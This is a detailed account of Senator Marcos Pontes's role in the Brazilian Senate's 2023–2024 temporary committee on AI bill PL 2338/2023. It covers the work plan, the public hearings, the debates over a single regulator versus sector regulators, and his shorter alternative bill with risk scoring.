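# Senator Marcos Pontes and the Brazilian Senate's Temporary Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2023–2024

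## The bill, the committee and the agenda Pontes helped set

PL 2338/2023 is a bill in Brazil's Congress to regulate artificial intelligence. The Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA) to consider it. The committee worked on the bill from August 2023 to December 2024 and sent the full Senate a rewritten text. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, was the committee's vice-president. He thought the original bill was too restrictive, and his first chance to influence it was the committee's work plan.

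### Where the bill came from

By early 2022 the Senate was considering three AI bills. Senators had introduced two, and the Chamber of Deputies (the lower house) had already passed the third, PL 21/2020. In a technical note for the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) objected that PL 21/2020 consisted mostly of principles and had no real enforcement arrangement. The bill also required an injured person to prove that whoever ran the AI system was at fault, even though such systems can be hard for even their developers to understand.

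In February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a panel of eighteen legal experts, the Committee of Jurists, to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes wrote its report. The panel heard more than seventy specialists and received 102 written submissions, according to Pacheco's justification for the resulting bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). The panel delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it under his own name in May 2023.

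### What the bill contained

The text had 45 articles. It opened with rights for anyone affected by an AI system: to know in advance that they are dealing with one, to get an explanation of its decision (normally within fifteen days), to contest decisions with significant effects, and to ask for a human to review them. They also had the right to protection from discrimination and to the protection of their personal data.

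The bill then set out risk classes and required suppliers to assess every system before putting it on the market. It prohibited systems of excessive risk, such as those that use subliminal techniques to push people into harmful behaviour, or that governments use to score citizens illegitimately or disproportionately. High-risk systems were legal but carried extra duties. The bill named fourteen high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, medical applications, criminal investigation and border control. The competent authority, the public body that would enforce the law, could add more.

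These extra duties required firms to document a high-risk system, log its operation, test it, check its data for bias and have it supervised by people who could overrule it or switch it off. Firms also had to produce an algorithmic impact assessment of the system's risks and benefits, keep it updated for as long as the system existed and make its conclusions public.

The precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Article 3 listed precaution among the principles for developing, deploying and using AI. Article 24 applied it by requiring impact assessments to also consider "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence when the use of a system might have irreversible or nearly irreversible effects.

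Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would bear civil liability for damage whether or not they were at fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault and require the firm to disprove it, the reverse of the Chamber's approach. The executive branch would designate the competent authority, which could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its group's Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per infraction. The authority could also authorise regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).

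### How the committee worked

Pacheco asked for a committee of thirteen full members and thirteen alternates. The Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), the agenda for the committee's second meeting, lists three full members from the PSD, two each from Podemos and the Liberal Party (PL), and one each from six other parties, including the governing PT. Carlos Viana of Podemos chaired the committee. Eduardo Gomes of the PL was the rapporteur, the senator who writes the committee's report and proposes the text to be voted on.

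The rapporteur has much of the power in such a committee. Senators propose amendments, and the rapporteur recommends accepting each one in full, in part or not at all. Most amendments change a clause or two, but a substitute text (*substitutivo*), the form Gomes's reports took, replaces the whole bill. Gomes could revise a report after presenting it by issuing a supplementary opinion, and he did so several times. Once the committee approves a report, it goes to the full Senate, where a vote for the substitute text sets aside the original bill and all the rival amendments. Pontes could propose as many amendments as he liked, but they were most likely to become law if Gomes included them in his text.

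The main dates come from the Senate's procedural record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*:

- 16 August 2023: the committee holds its first meeting, with 120 days to do its work.
- 12 September 2023: it approves a work plan.
- 17 October to 1 November 2023: it holds ten public hearings.
- 28 November 2023: Pontes tables Amendment No. 1, a complete alternative bill.
- 7 June 2024: Gomes files his first report, and eleven days later a new one.
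- 1 to 9 July 2024: three more hearings, a supplementary opinion, then a postponement.
- 4 September 2024: the committee holds its last hearing.
- 28 November to 5 December 2024: Gomes files further supplementary opinions, and the committee approves the final one.
- 10 December 2024: the full Senate passes the text, with four senators recording their opposition.

The committee's work, planned for 120 days, took nearly sixteen months. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. That October, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, rapporteur of the Chamber's own special committee, said generative AI had completely changed the view people held when the discussions began.

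### Pontes and the first meeting

Pontes represents São Paulo and belongs to the PL, the same party as Gomes. In his curriculum vitae, Marcos Pontes (2023) describes himself as an astronaut, engineer and test pilot. He flew to the International Space Station in 2006, becoming the first Brazilian in space, according to a later Senado Federal session, and his parliamentary name includes "Astronauta". He was science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro when Brazil issued its 2021 AI Strategy.

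The first meeting lasted eighteen minutes. Pontes opened it, declared Viana and himself elected by acclamation under a prior agreement, and gave up the chair. Viana then spoke about systems whose creators do not know exactly how they work, and about racial discrimination in social programmes. Pontes began with AI's usefulness. He said people already live with AI in their phones and satellite navigation, so they need the education to work alongside it.

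In the Senado Federal's transcript *1ª Reunião* (2023), Pontes says categorically that technology "transforms jobs and creates jobs" and does not take them away. He offered no figures, and the work plan later listed effects on the labour market as a matter still to be examined.

Pontes's main idea was that AI is "an excellent adviser" to human decisions. In his view, a machine can gather and analyse far more data than a person can, but people, with their sensitivity and emotion, make the decision and bear responsibility for it. The bill addressed systems that already produced decisions about credit or public benefits, which the people affected needed a way to contest. It required a final human decision only where the effects might be hard to reverse or might endanger someone's life or physical safety. Pontes and the bill's drafters agreed that humans should stay in charge, but differed on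 how much law that requires.

Pontes ended by proposing that the committee examine AI from three angles: the development of software and hardware, its applications in different sectors, and the implications of those applications. All three would fall within what he called a legal wrapper. He wanted the resulting law to prevent ethical problems and invasions of privacy without holding back Brazilian companies. Four weeks later he used much the same scheme to edit the work plan.

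### The work plan, item by item

Gomes brought a draft plan with seven headings to the meeting of 12 September. The first was the opening presentation, and the second, on general aspects of AI, covered definitions and history. Pontes asked to add an item 2.3 on developing technologies for AI, and mentioned quantum computing and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. He wanted the committee to invite the companies that build these technologies.

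He did not change the wording of the third heading, foreign regulation, but he wanted the comparison to cover what had failed abroad as well as what had worked, and why some countries were changing their approach.

The fourth heading contained most of the material on protection: prohibited practices, liability, privacy, transparency, bias and risk. Pontes accepted all of it. He said that fear of a disruptive technology is natural and right, and he compared AI with nuclear technology, which is used in diagnosis and medicine but also has harmful uses. He argued that protecting the individual should therefore be a barrier that nobody may cross. The comparison is odd for someone who wanted a light law, because governments license nuclear reactors before they can operate.

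Pontes pushed hardest on the fifth heading. He proposed renaming it from "Impacts of AI and innovation" to "Applications of AI", and he objected to item 5.3, "Innovation and the precautionary principle". He understood the principle as a warning about the risks of an activity. He thought it was enough to protect the individual, without further burdening innovation itself. Otherwise, he argued, Brazil might restrict something that another country allowed and end up importing it.

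In the Senado Federal's transcript *2ª Reunião* (2023), Viana, the chair, asks Pontes, "what you are proposing is the removal of the precautionary principle?" Pontes answers, "Simply the context of innovation, that's all" (*"Simplesmente o contexto da inovação, só"*). Viana repeats, "The context of innovation?", and Pontes says, "Innovation and artificial intelligence." Viana makes a sound of assent. Pontes then reverses the order to "Artificial intelligence and innovation, something like that", and moves on.

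It is unclear whether he was asking for precaution to be deleted. He may have meant that the committee could discuss precaution as long as it left innovation out of that discussion. But his last wording sounds like a new title for item 5.3 that omits precaution. Either way, he was editing a list of discussion topics, and the bill's two precaution clauses stayed in place.

The committee should have examined his reason more closely. The bill required every system to be assessed before it reached the market or went into service, with no exemption for foreign products, so an imported high-risk system would have faced the same duties as a Brazilian one. Restrictions could still have driven research and jobs abroad, a fair concern for a former science minister, but they would not obviously have let the restricted products back into Brazil.

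Pontes also asked for a new item 5.5, on AI in strategic sectors such as industry, health, security, education and agriculture. People from those sectors could explain the risks they had faced and how they already handled them, sometimes under their own rules. He skipped the sixth heading, on copyright and intellectual property. He added an item 7.3, on cybersecurity and sovereignty, to the seventh heading, on public services, because AI combined with quantum computing could make security a very serious problem.

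Gomes accepted all the proposed changes. He then added an eighth heading, on who should regulate AI, and said the committee should strengthen the national data protection agency. The members approved the plan with both sets of changes, but nobody read the new item 5.3 back into the record. Pontes had asked how to request hearings and said he already had several requests prepared.

### Fear of AI and the case for precaution

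He returned to the subject in an opinion article for the political news site Congresso em Foco on 21 May 2024, about two and a half weeks before Gomes filed his first report. Its title says that fear of AI cannot hold back Brazil's competitiveness. Pontes wrote that fear is useful because it keeps people from decisions that threaten their safety or money, but that it must not paralyse them. He considered not using AI riskier than using it. He also argued that a law can regulate only the applications of a technology, not the technology itself, and that the original text needed to look beyond legal questions to research, competitiveness and jobs.

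The same article warns against haste in writing the law. In an interview with Congresso em Foco that July, Pontes explained his caution about legislation by comparing Brazil to a driver on a dark, foggy stretch of the BR-101 highway, who does better to stay behind a truck whose driver knows the road and watch its lights. He was less cautious about using the technology, reasoning that a country can reduce only the risks it understands and that it comes to understand AI by using it.

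Supporters of precaution also start from the fact that nobody yet knows how likely a harm is. They argue that when the harm may be permanent, waiting for experience means that somebody suffers it first. The research institute LAPIN devoted one of the seven parts of its submission to the Committee of Jurists to this principle. LAPIN researchers Azevedo and colleagues later proposed many changes to the bill's list of principles but left the precaution clause unchanged.

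Azevedo and colleagues note that commercial facial recognition had worked better on white men than on Black people and women, in a country where more than half the population identifies as Black or mixed-race. They also point to reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil after mistaken matches. These harms were on record by 2023, so this is evidence for preventing known harms, but it also weakens the case for Pontes's barrier around the individual. Azevedo and colleagues trace discrimination to the data and the design, so they want duties to begin when a system is conceived, during the innovation stage that Pontes hoped to leave free.

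## The fourteen public hearings and what Pontes said in them

After settling its work plan, the committee invited outsiders to discuss its topics. It held ten hearings in a little over two weeks in 2023 and four more in 2024, after Gomes had begun filing his reports. The Senate's procedural record for Pacheco's bill lists 101 appearances by 94 people.

| Date | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Final report of the Committee of Jurists | 5 |
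| 18 October 2023 | Universities and research institutions | 4 |
| 19 October 2023 | General legal and technical aspects of AI | 8 |
| 19 October 2023 | Health | 6 |
| 24 October 2023 | Regulatory approaches in Brazil and abroad | 6 |
| 25 October 2023 | Impacts on innovation, competitiveness, education and jobs | 8 |
| 26 October 2023 | Central aspects of regulation, including risk, liability and human oversight | 10 |
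| 31 October 2023 | Elections and the spread of information | 9 |
| 31 October 2023 | Cybercrime and criminal justice | 5 |
| 1 November 2023 | Industry, agriculture, government, finance and the courts | 8 |
| 1 July 2024 | Risk assessment and risk classes | 7 |
| 2 July 2024 | The bill in general | 9 |
| 3 July 2024 | Governance and impact assessments | 11 |
| 4 September 2024 | Self-regulation and good practice | 5 |

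Each hearing needed a senator's request and the committee's approval. Gomes obtained seven of the 2023 hearings through a single request. Pontes requested the one on universities and the one on 1 November, whose topic was close to the item on strategic sectors he had added to the work plan. The health hearing came from a separate request. Pontes obtained all four 2024 hearings through one request, which the committee approved on 18 June.

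Pontes chaired the hearings of 24 and 25 October and took over from Gomes partway through the one on 26 October. The chair introduces the speakers, keeps time and reads out questions from the public. Pontes also commented on many of the presentations, and those comments are the best evidence of what he took from them.

### One regulator or many

Pontes opened the hearing of 24 October by suggesting that Brazil's existing agencies should enforce the law, each handling AI in its own area (Senado Federal, *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). He argued that AI cuts across every sector and that these agencies already know their fields. He added that a council or similar central body could pool their information and make decisions for the country.

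Miriam Wimmer, a director of the national data protection authority (ANPD), spoke first and disagreed. She wanted a central authority with the final say within the administration on how to interpret the law and the power to apply its penalties. Sector regulators would still write rules for their own fields, consistent with the general law, and would meet in a permanent forum. She argued that without a central authority, agencies would overlap and interpret the same law differently, leaving companies and citizens unsure how it applied to them.

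She based this on the ANPD's almost three years of working alongside other regulators under the data protection law, which also applies to nearly every sector. The AI bill resembled that law in its rights to explanation and review, its risk-based duties and its impact assessments. Wimmer also had an institutional interest, since she thought the ANPD could take on the role and asked for the independence and autonomy it would need.

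The strongest case against her came from another public official, Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, data protection officer at the Brazilian Mint. He argued that the bill claimed to regulate risks but defined its scope by technology. A driverless car, for example, can crash because of a faulty sensor that involves no AI. An employer can program ordinary software to reject women of childbearing age, and the bill would not cover it. Since the risks differ so much between cars, medicine and credit, Ferreira wanted sector regulators to write the detailed rules, which they could update without a new law. He expected a central authority to overlap with them even if it only coordinated, and he thought coordination was a job for elected government.

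Ferreira also described two trade-offs. A model trained on data from too few people in a minority group makes more mistakes about that group, so strict limits on collecting sensitive data can worsen discrimination. Some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so requiring explanations can push developers towards less accurate ones.

Pontes also objected to the bill's liability rules. A drug company is not liable for a side effect that it disclosed and the regulator accepted after weighing risks and benefits. Under the bill, he said, the supplier of a medical AI system would be liable for a wrong prediction even if the system made fewer mistakes than doctors.

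The other four speakers were less directly opposed to one another:

- Abraão Balbino e Silva of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, wanted a law of principles with transparency rules before prohibitions. He said a new regulator needs years to become competent, and that a country that does not develop its own AI will suffer the biases of other people's.
- Hélio Ferreira Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce said Canada had invested in research for years before drafting its AI law. He worried about overlapping powers but still saw a role for an authority on questions that cross sectors.
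- Susana Aires de Sousa, a law professor at Coimbra, explained the European Union's draft regulation, which then exempted systems built solely for scientific research. She warned against naivety about uses such as predicting who will commit a crime.
- Loren Spíndola of Abes, a software industry association, thought existing consumer, civil and data protection law already covered many harms. She objected to the bill's detailed governance duties, which she feared would burden start-ups.

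Spíndola also said that Brazil would not have ChatGPT if the bill had already been law, because nobody knew of ChatGPT when the bill was proposed. In fact, OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the jurists delivered their draft and five months before Pacheco introduced the bill. She cited no clause that would have kept it out of Brazil. Wimmer replied that regulatory sandboxes are a way to reconcile innovation with people's rights.

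Pontes did not respond to Wimmer's argument for a central authority or give a view on sanctions, which were also among the day's topics. He closed by agreeing that the country should not rush. He compared AI to a young plant whose fruits nobody yet knows, and said people should prepare for unexpected or risky results without stunting its growth.

The next day he treated the question of the regulator as nearly settled. In the Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he replied to Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had helped draft the earlier bill PL 21/2020 and favoured regulation by sector. He told her the presentations were making it clear that a single regulator for all sectors was "practically unworkable" (*"praticamente inviável"*). Several speakers held that view. Luciano Vieira de Araújo of the University of São Paulo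 feared a "super-agency", and Affonso Parga Nina of the technology association Brasscom also opposed one. But Wimmer had argued the opposite the day before, in a hearing Pontes chaired.

Pontes went further on 26 October, after Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, spoke. Badaró asked whether it might be better to wait for harms to appear before legislating, and said he had no preference between Anatel, the ANPD and a new authority. In reply, Pontes raised his idea for a council of sector regulators and said "we are going to propose this solution". He suggested housing the council in the GSI, the presidency's institutional security office, or in another existing body (Senado Federal, *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023).

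Pontes and Wimmer both wanted sector regulators to keep their powers and meet regularly. They differed on who should decide when two regulators disagree, and who should act when no single regulator clearly covers an AI system, such as hiring software used in every industry. A council could settle such cases, but it would need some of the powers Wimmer wanted for a central authority, and a council inside the presidency would have a weaker claim to the independence she asked for.

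### Regulating what nobody can predict

Pontes argued most often in these hearings that legislators cannot regulate a technology whose development they cannot foresee. On 25 October, Ana Amelia Menna Barreto of the Brazilian Bar Institute wanted the law to set clear principles and general duties, with firms working out their own compliance rules within them. Pontes agreed that the law should be flexible and based on principles. He returned to his plant metaphor, saying that fencing the plant in too early may lose good fruit, though people who do not know how to use the fruit may poison themselves.

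Tauk had said that the earlier bill was never meant as a race to regulate. Pontes told her there was no hurry, and quoted a teacher from his technical school: measure ten times and make the thing once. Few countries had finished an AI law by then, so the advice was reasonable. It is weaker as an argument against the bill, which mostly regulated existing uses such as credit scoring and hiring, because uncertainty about future AI does not make those uses harder to describe.

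He made this argument better on 26 October. He said lawmakers can imagine how people will use AI and require care over personal data, ethics and discrimination, but they can't do the same for its development, because a law on development would be out of date the next day. He also repeated his September argument about imports, adding that Brazil would import the problems too, including whatever the machine had learned from foreign data. This addition, which is close to what Balbino had said two days before, makes the argument more persuasive.

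Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, an internet research institute, had rejected the idea that innovation and regulation are opposed at the same hearing. She argued that clear duties give companies legal certainty, and she called for a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public spaces because both harm Black Brazilians most. In his comments after the next speaker, Pontes credited her with the point that people should be at the centre of the law, and accepted that AI could discriminate. He did not respond to the proposed bans.

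Pontes did not take a position on the bill's risk classes on 24 or 25 October either, although speakers raised the subject. Araújo complained that the high-risk class covered education. His group was adding AI to a free online course on public procurement with more than 25,000 students, and he feared that volunteer teachers would leave if the law made them liable without fault. Pontes answered by recalling the AI research centres created during his time as minister.

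### Explanations and human oversight

Pontes saw a technical obstacle to explaining the decisions of AI systems. He told Tauk that a person can go back over the steps that led to a conclusion, but a machine-learning system produces its answer from its training data and the weights in its network (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it hard to give reasons. Demi Getschko, who runs the organisation behind Brazil's .br internet domain, made much the same point later that afternoon. He said that a chess program that learned to beat a grandmaster cannot explain why it won in a way that would let anyone stop it.

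The bill gave people a right to an explanation, which is hard to provide when nobody can explain the system. Pontes described this difficulty but did not propose a solution. Tauk, thinking mainly of trade secrets, proposed a partial one. Firms would disclose a system's purpose and risks and the minimum a person needs to bring a claim, and would have to prove that anything they withheld was secret. The bill also gave people a right to request human review, which someone refused a loan needs more when nobody can explain the system that refused it.

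Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, argued on 26 October that AI does not always have to outperform people to be useful. He said a bomb-disposal robot that succeeds 50 or 60% of the time may be preferable to a human expert who succeeds 90% of the time, because a failure destroys a machine rather than killing a person. For surgery, he wanted proof that the robot was much better than the doctors. In general, he thought the law should be stricter the more a system replaces human decisions, and should not regulate systems that only make recommendations.

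Pontes agreed that people must make the important decisions because, he said, just decisions come from emotion and the logical decision is not always the just one. He did not defend this claim, which is a strange one to rely on in a debate about discrimination, where human feelings are part of the problem. His example from aviation was better. An airliner may have an autopilot and AI assistance, but the human pilot commands it and is responsible for the 200 people on board.

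Pontes wanted very demanding tests for any machine that does take over. As a test pilot, he had let aircraft land automatically while he stood ready to take control within seconds. He said the makers of such a system have to show a rate of about one accident in a billion landings before it can carry passengers. He was endorsing strict approval before use, at least where lives are at stake. This fits his view that the law should regulate applications, but is harder to reconcile with his talk of fences around plants.

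A day earlier he had described a weakness in human control. Douglas Gavioli, a member of the public from São Paulo, had written that dependence on AI could undermine people's ability to think for themselves. Pontes replied that people tend to choose whatever takes the least effort. He said drivers follow satellite navigation to the wrong place because they have stopped checking it. Pilots face the same temptation, he said, so they need more training to take over suddenly, for instance on an instrument approach among the mountains of Rio de Janeiro.

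Araújo had made a related argument that afternoon. Human reviewers, Araújo said, are expensive, get tired and have their own biases, and at the scale on which AI operates they may miss its errors while giving everyone a false sense of security. Together, these two points pose a problem for Parentoni's exemption, because a system that only recommends can end up deciding if officials approve whatever it recommends. Pontes did not make that connection when he replied to Parentoni, but his account of autopilots supports it.

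### Jobs, the Amazon and long-term danger

In August Pontes had said that technology creates jobs and does not take them away, but he was more careful on 25 October. Alisson Possa, speaking for the parliamentary caucus of the services sector, cited OECD research suggesting that AI helps workers who know how to use it and hurts those who do not. He wanted the law to require the government to plan for training. Pontes replied that Brazil had unfilled technology jobs and many people looking for work, and that vocational education could connect them. When Nina estimated that the country needed to train 160,000 technology workers a year, at least 20,000 of them in AI, Pontes said that education moves more slowly than technology and that the gap would keep growing unless education sped up.

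Pontes's least satisfactory exchange that day was with Time'i Awaete-Assurini, an Indigenous leader from the Xingu region of the Amazon. Time'i said that miners were destroying forests and rivers to extract materials used in technology. He called Altamira, the municipality near his territory, the most monitored in Brazil, but said that nobody had a real dialogue with his people. He feared that AI would become another tool to "monitor and colonise" them, and asked for training, information and a benefit for the community.

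Pontes agreed that tradition and technology should go together, then described a monitoring project. He said it used cameras, microphones and AI to monitor the Mamirauá reserve around the clock and could tell animals from human intruders. He also talked about telemedicine, internet access and solar-powered water filters. Such a monitoring system could provide the help against illegal miners that Time'i wanted, but Pontes did not answer Time'i's question about who controls the monitoring and whether the people living there have any say in it.

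Pontes said almost nothing about long-term danger on 24 and 25 October. He compared the misuse of AI to the atomic bomb, but he did not discuss people losing control of AI systems. He came closest when responding to Henrique Puglia, another member of the public, who had written that only humans have creativity and feelings. "For now, correct," Pontes said, adding that you never know what lies ahead. Puglia's comment was about what people can do that machines cannot, so Pontes's reply is weak evidence of any view about catastrophic risk. On 26 October he raised a narrower concern about letting machines decide matters of life and death.

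### The hearings of 2024

The second round had a clearer purpose because the speakers now had Gomes's draft to criticise. Pontes had proposed guests from the software industry, a start-up and a platform association. Between 25 and 28 June, senators Daniella Ribeiro, Alessandro Vieira, Vanderlan Cardoso and Izalci Lucas each filed a request to add speakers, and Senator Carlos Portinho filed two.

The hearing of 1 July dealt with the part of the bill that mattered most to companies. It covered the preliminary assessment of systems, the definitions of excessive and high risk, and the criteria for sorting systems into those classes. Five of the seven speakers represented companies or business associations:

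- Marcelo Almeida of Abes
- Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the start-up Talisman IA
- Felipe França of Conselho Digital, the platform association
- Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI)
- Rodrigo Scotti of Abria, the Brazilian AI association

The other two, Ana Bialer and Patricia Peck, sat on national councils for data protection and cybersecurity. Bialer was also a consultant to Movimento Brasil Competitivo, which campaigns on competitiveness. Nobody represented a digital-rights group, a consumer body or a union, although the classes would determine which systems required extra protection for the public.

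The next day, Paula Guedes spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Artur Romeu for Reporters Without Borders, Bianca Berti for Transparência Brasil and Carlos Coninck Júnior for the trade union federation CUT. The panel also included two industry associations, two professors and Badaró, this time representing the bar association.

The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared at the 3 July hearing, along with a children's author and a representative of dubbing artists. Google, the banking federation Febraban and two start-ups were also represented. In April, music, press and broadcasting organisations had written to the Senate asking for the bill to protect creative work. Copyright was not the stated subject of any of the ten hearings in 2023, and no artist had spoken at them.

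The last hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation, in which companies write and police their own rules. Menna Barreto had defended a mixed form the year before, with principles set in law and details left to firms. Two of the five speakers came from Washington: Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership. The others were the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado, Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, and Christina Aires Correa Lima, a lawyer for the CNI. The panel included no union, artist or regulator, though a regulator might have explained how to check that firms keep their promises.

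### Who got to speak

Sorting the speakers by the first affiliation in the procedural record shows how much the second round differed from the first.

| Affiliation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 24 | 3 |
| Public bodies, including regulators and courts | 14 | 3 |
| Companies and business associations | 11 | 14 |
| Non-profit and professional bodies, including one independent lawyer | 20 | 7 |
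| Artists and trade unions | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 32 |

Business accounted for about 16% of the appearances in 2023 and 44% in 2024, while the share of universities fell from 35% to 9%. Some of the classifications are debatable, but the shift is too large to depend on them. Moving Bialer from public bodies to business, for example, would raise the business share only slightly.

Pontes was not solely responsible for this. He requested the 2024 hearings, but other senators added guests, and he had also requested the 2023 hearing at which all four speakers came from universities or research institutions. Senators from other parties could also get speakers invited. Rodrigues thanked Alessandro Vieira's office for proposing Iris in 2023.

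The totals are also a poor guide to speakers' opinions. Wimmer and Ferreira both count as public officials, but they disagreed about the central question of 24 October. Araújo, a professor, shared many of the software industry's complaints. Juliano Maranhão, another professor, accounts for three appearances. The totals show that nobody from a rights group spoke on 1 July, but not whether such a speaker would have changed Pontes's mind. He had listened to Wimmer for ten minutes and called a single regulator unworkable the next day.

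## The alternative bill Pontes tabled in November 2023

Four weeks after the last hearing of 2023, Pontes turned his objections to Pacheco's bill into a complete alternative. According to the Senate's procedural record for the bill, the committee received his text, Amendment No. 1, on 28 November and sent it to Gomes for analysis. The text was only partly the light law Pontes had wanted since September. It had 22 articles where the bill had 45, and it left out the bill's chapter of rights for people affected by AI, but it added duties for developers that the bill did not contain.

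The main sources for the amendment's contents are two short summaries, which describe its subjects but give almost none of its wording. Gomes (2024) summarized it chapter by chapter in his first report. Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Amendment* is a law firm's one-page list of the changes it considered most relevant. The Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for the committee's meeting of 18 June 2024, reprints Pacheco's bill but gives only Gomes's summary of the amendment.

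### Nine chapters against nine

| Chapter | Pacheco's bill | Pontes's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions, foundations and principles | Definitions, foundations, objectives and principles |
| II | Rights of people affected by AI | Principles for protecting the human species and personal data |
| III | Risk classes | Public support for developing and using AI |
| IV | Governance duties | Risk assessment |
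| V | Civil liability | Duties of developers and operators by level of risk |
| VI | Codes of good practice | The competent authority and a National Council on AI |
| VII | Reporting of serious incidents | Guidelines on the human treatment of AI |
| VIII | Supervision, penalties and support for innovation | Liability for damage |
| IX | Final provisions | Final provisions |

Chapter II of the amendment contained only Article 5, leaving 17 articles for the seven chapters after it. The bill had eight articles on rights and another eight on governance. A law as short as the amendment has to leave much of the detail to later regulations. That fits Pontes's argument for flexibility, since an agency can change a regulation faster than Congress can change a law. But companies and citizens would have had to wait for those regulations to learn exactly what the law required.

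Neither summary mentions fines or some of the bill's more specific rules, such as the requirement that police have a federal law and a court order before using continuous remote biometric identification in public places. Both summaries are so brief that they could easily omit these provisions even if Pontes kept them.

There was less disagreement about general principles. Campos Thomaz Advogados reports that the amendment contained new principles but does not list them. Gomes found that the principles in the various AI bills largely converged on transparency, safety, human rights and freedom from discrimination, alongside innovation. He later included the amendment's principles in his own text.

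### The human species and the treatment of AI

Two chapters of the amendment had no counterpart in the bill, and Gomes gives each a single sentence. He writes that Chapter II dealt with principles for protecting "the human species and personal data" (*"da espécie humana e dos dados pessoais"*), but he does not state any of the principles or explain why Pontes put the two subjects together.

Little evidence suggests that the phrase "human species" reflected a concern about human extinction or losing control of AI. Pontes had said almost nothing about such dangers at the October hearings he chaired, and the chapter's other subject was data protection.

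Gomes describes Chapter VII as guidelines on *"o tratamento humano à inteligência artificial"*. *Humano* can mean "human" or "humane", so the phrase could refer to how people should handle AI systems or to treating those systems humanely. Gomes does not say which is meant, and Campos Thomaz Advogados leaves both chapters off its list. The title alone is not a reason to think that Pontes had a view on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

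### Scoring risk instead of listing uses

The bill classified a system mainly by its use. A system for any of the fourteen listed purposes was high-risk, however well it worked. Under Pontes's Chapter IV, according to Gomes, the assessment would depend on probability and negative impact. Engineers often give each of these a score and multiply them:

risk = probability × impact

They may instead use a grid that assigns each combination to a level. Neither summary specifies which method and scales Pontes chose, where he set the cutoffs between levels, or who would do the scoring.

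If a supermarket chain uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, the program is high-risk because Article 17 of the bill lists the screening of candidates. The supplier must document and test the program, check it for bias and carry out an impact assessment, even if the supplier can show that the program is accurate.

In an invented example of Pontes's approach, probability and impact are each scored from 1 to 5 and multiplied, and the strictest duties start at a score of 12. The developer thinks unfair rejections are unlikely (2) and considers each one a moderate harm (3) because the applicant can try another employer, so the score is 6. An outside tester then finds that the program often ranks women below equally qualified men, which raises the probability to 4. The tester also learns that several chains use the same program, which leaves a rejected applicant few other places to try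 and raises the impact to 4. The score is now 16, so the strictest duties apply even though the program has not changed.

A score has advantages over a list. With a score, Araújo could have argued that mistakes in his free course on public procurement do little damage. A score could also catch a dangerous use that nobody had thought to list.

The weakness of Pontes's scoring method is that a developer may not know the risk before doing the work that the strictest duties require. In the example, testing revealed the bias, but a developer who starts from a score of 6 might never have to run that test. The original bill also used probability and severity, but only after a system was on the high-risk list. The system's impact assessment then had to estimate the likelihood of harm, the number of people it might affect and how serious it would be. In Pontes's text, the estimate would help decide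 which duties applied.

Scoring works well for automatic landing, which Pontes has experience with, because everyone agrees on what counts as a crash and engineers can gather evidence about how often a system fails. An unfair rejection is harder to recognise and count. Scores are least reliable for rare, irreversible harms whose probability nobody knows. For those cases, the bill required assessors to consider even speculative evidence. Neither summary mentions an equivalent rule in the amendment.

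Two weeks later, Viana, the committee's chair, proposed narrower changes in two amendments. They kept the list of high-risk uses but removed credit scoring from it, limited the entry on biometric identification to criminal investigation and public security by the state, and abolished the authority's power to add new uses. This would have been more predictable for companies than Pontes's method, because the law itself would have listed the high-risk uses.

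### The missing chapter of rights

Campos Thomaz Advogados lists the "exclusion of rights of affected individuals" among the alternative's main changes. The original bill entitled a job applicant to learn, before the hiring program assessed her, what the system did, what kinds of personal data it used and what part people played in the decision. If it rejected her, she could ask for the main factors behind the result, correct wrong data, request a human review, and contest a conclusion that rested on statistically unreliable methods or ignored her individual characteristics. Article 6 let her defend these rights before a public agency or in court, alone or as part of a group.

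Under the amendment, she would have depended on general principles, the developer's duties, the liability rules and laws already in force. Those laws include Brazil's data protection law, which has its own rights to explanation and review, and neither summary suggests that Pontes wanted to repeal it. The bill, by contrast, would have added rights designed for AI, including information before the decision and a final human decision in the most serious cases.

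In his justification for the bill, which the Senado Federal printed with the June agenda, Pacheco called the individual the most vulnerable party. He denied any trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating new industries, and expected clear rules to give companies the legal certainty to innovate. Three months before Pontes tabled his text, Azevedo and colleagues took a similar view in the civil-society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), writing that regulation could support innovation, scientific progress and a more productive public administration. They warned that without active responsibility for transparency and diversity, the law would end up endorsing structural discrimination.

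There is also a practical argument for rights that people can enforce themselves. If a company answers only to a regulator, the regulator has to notice the problem and decide to act. Rejected applicants may notice it first, and a right to an explanation helps them find out whether they have a case.

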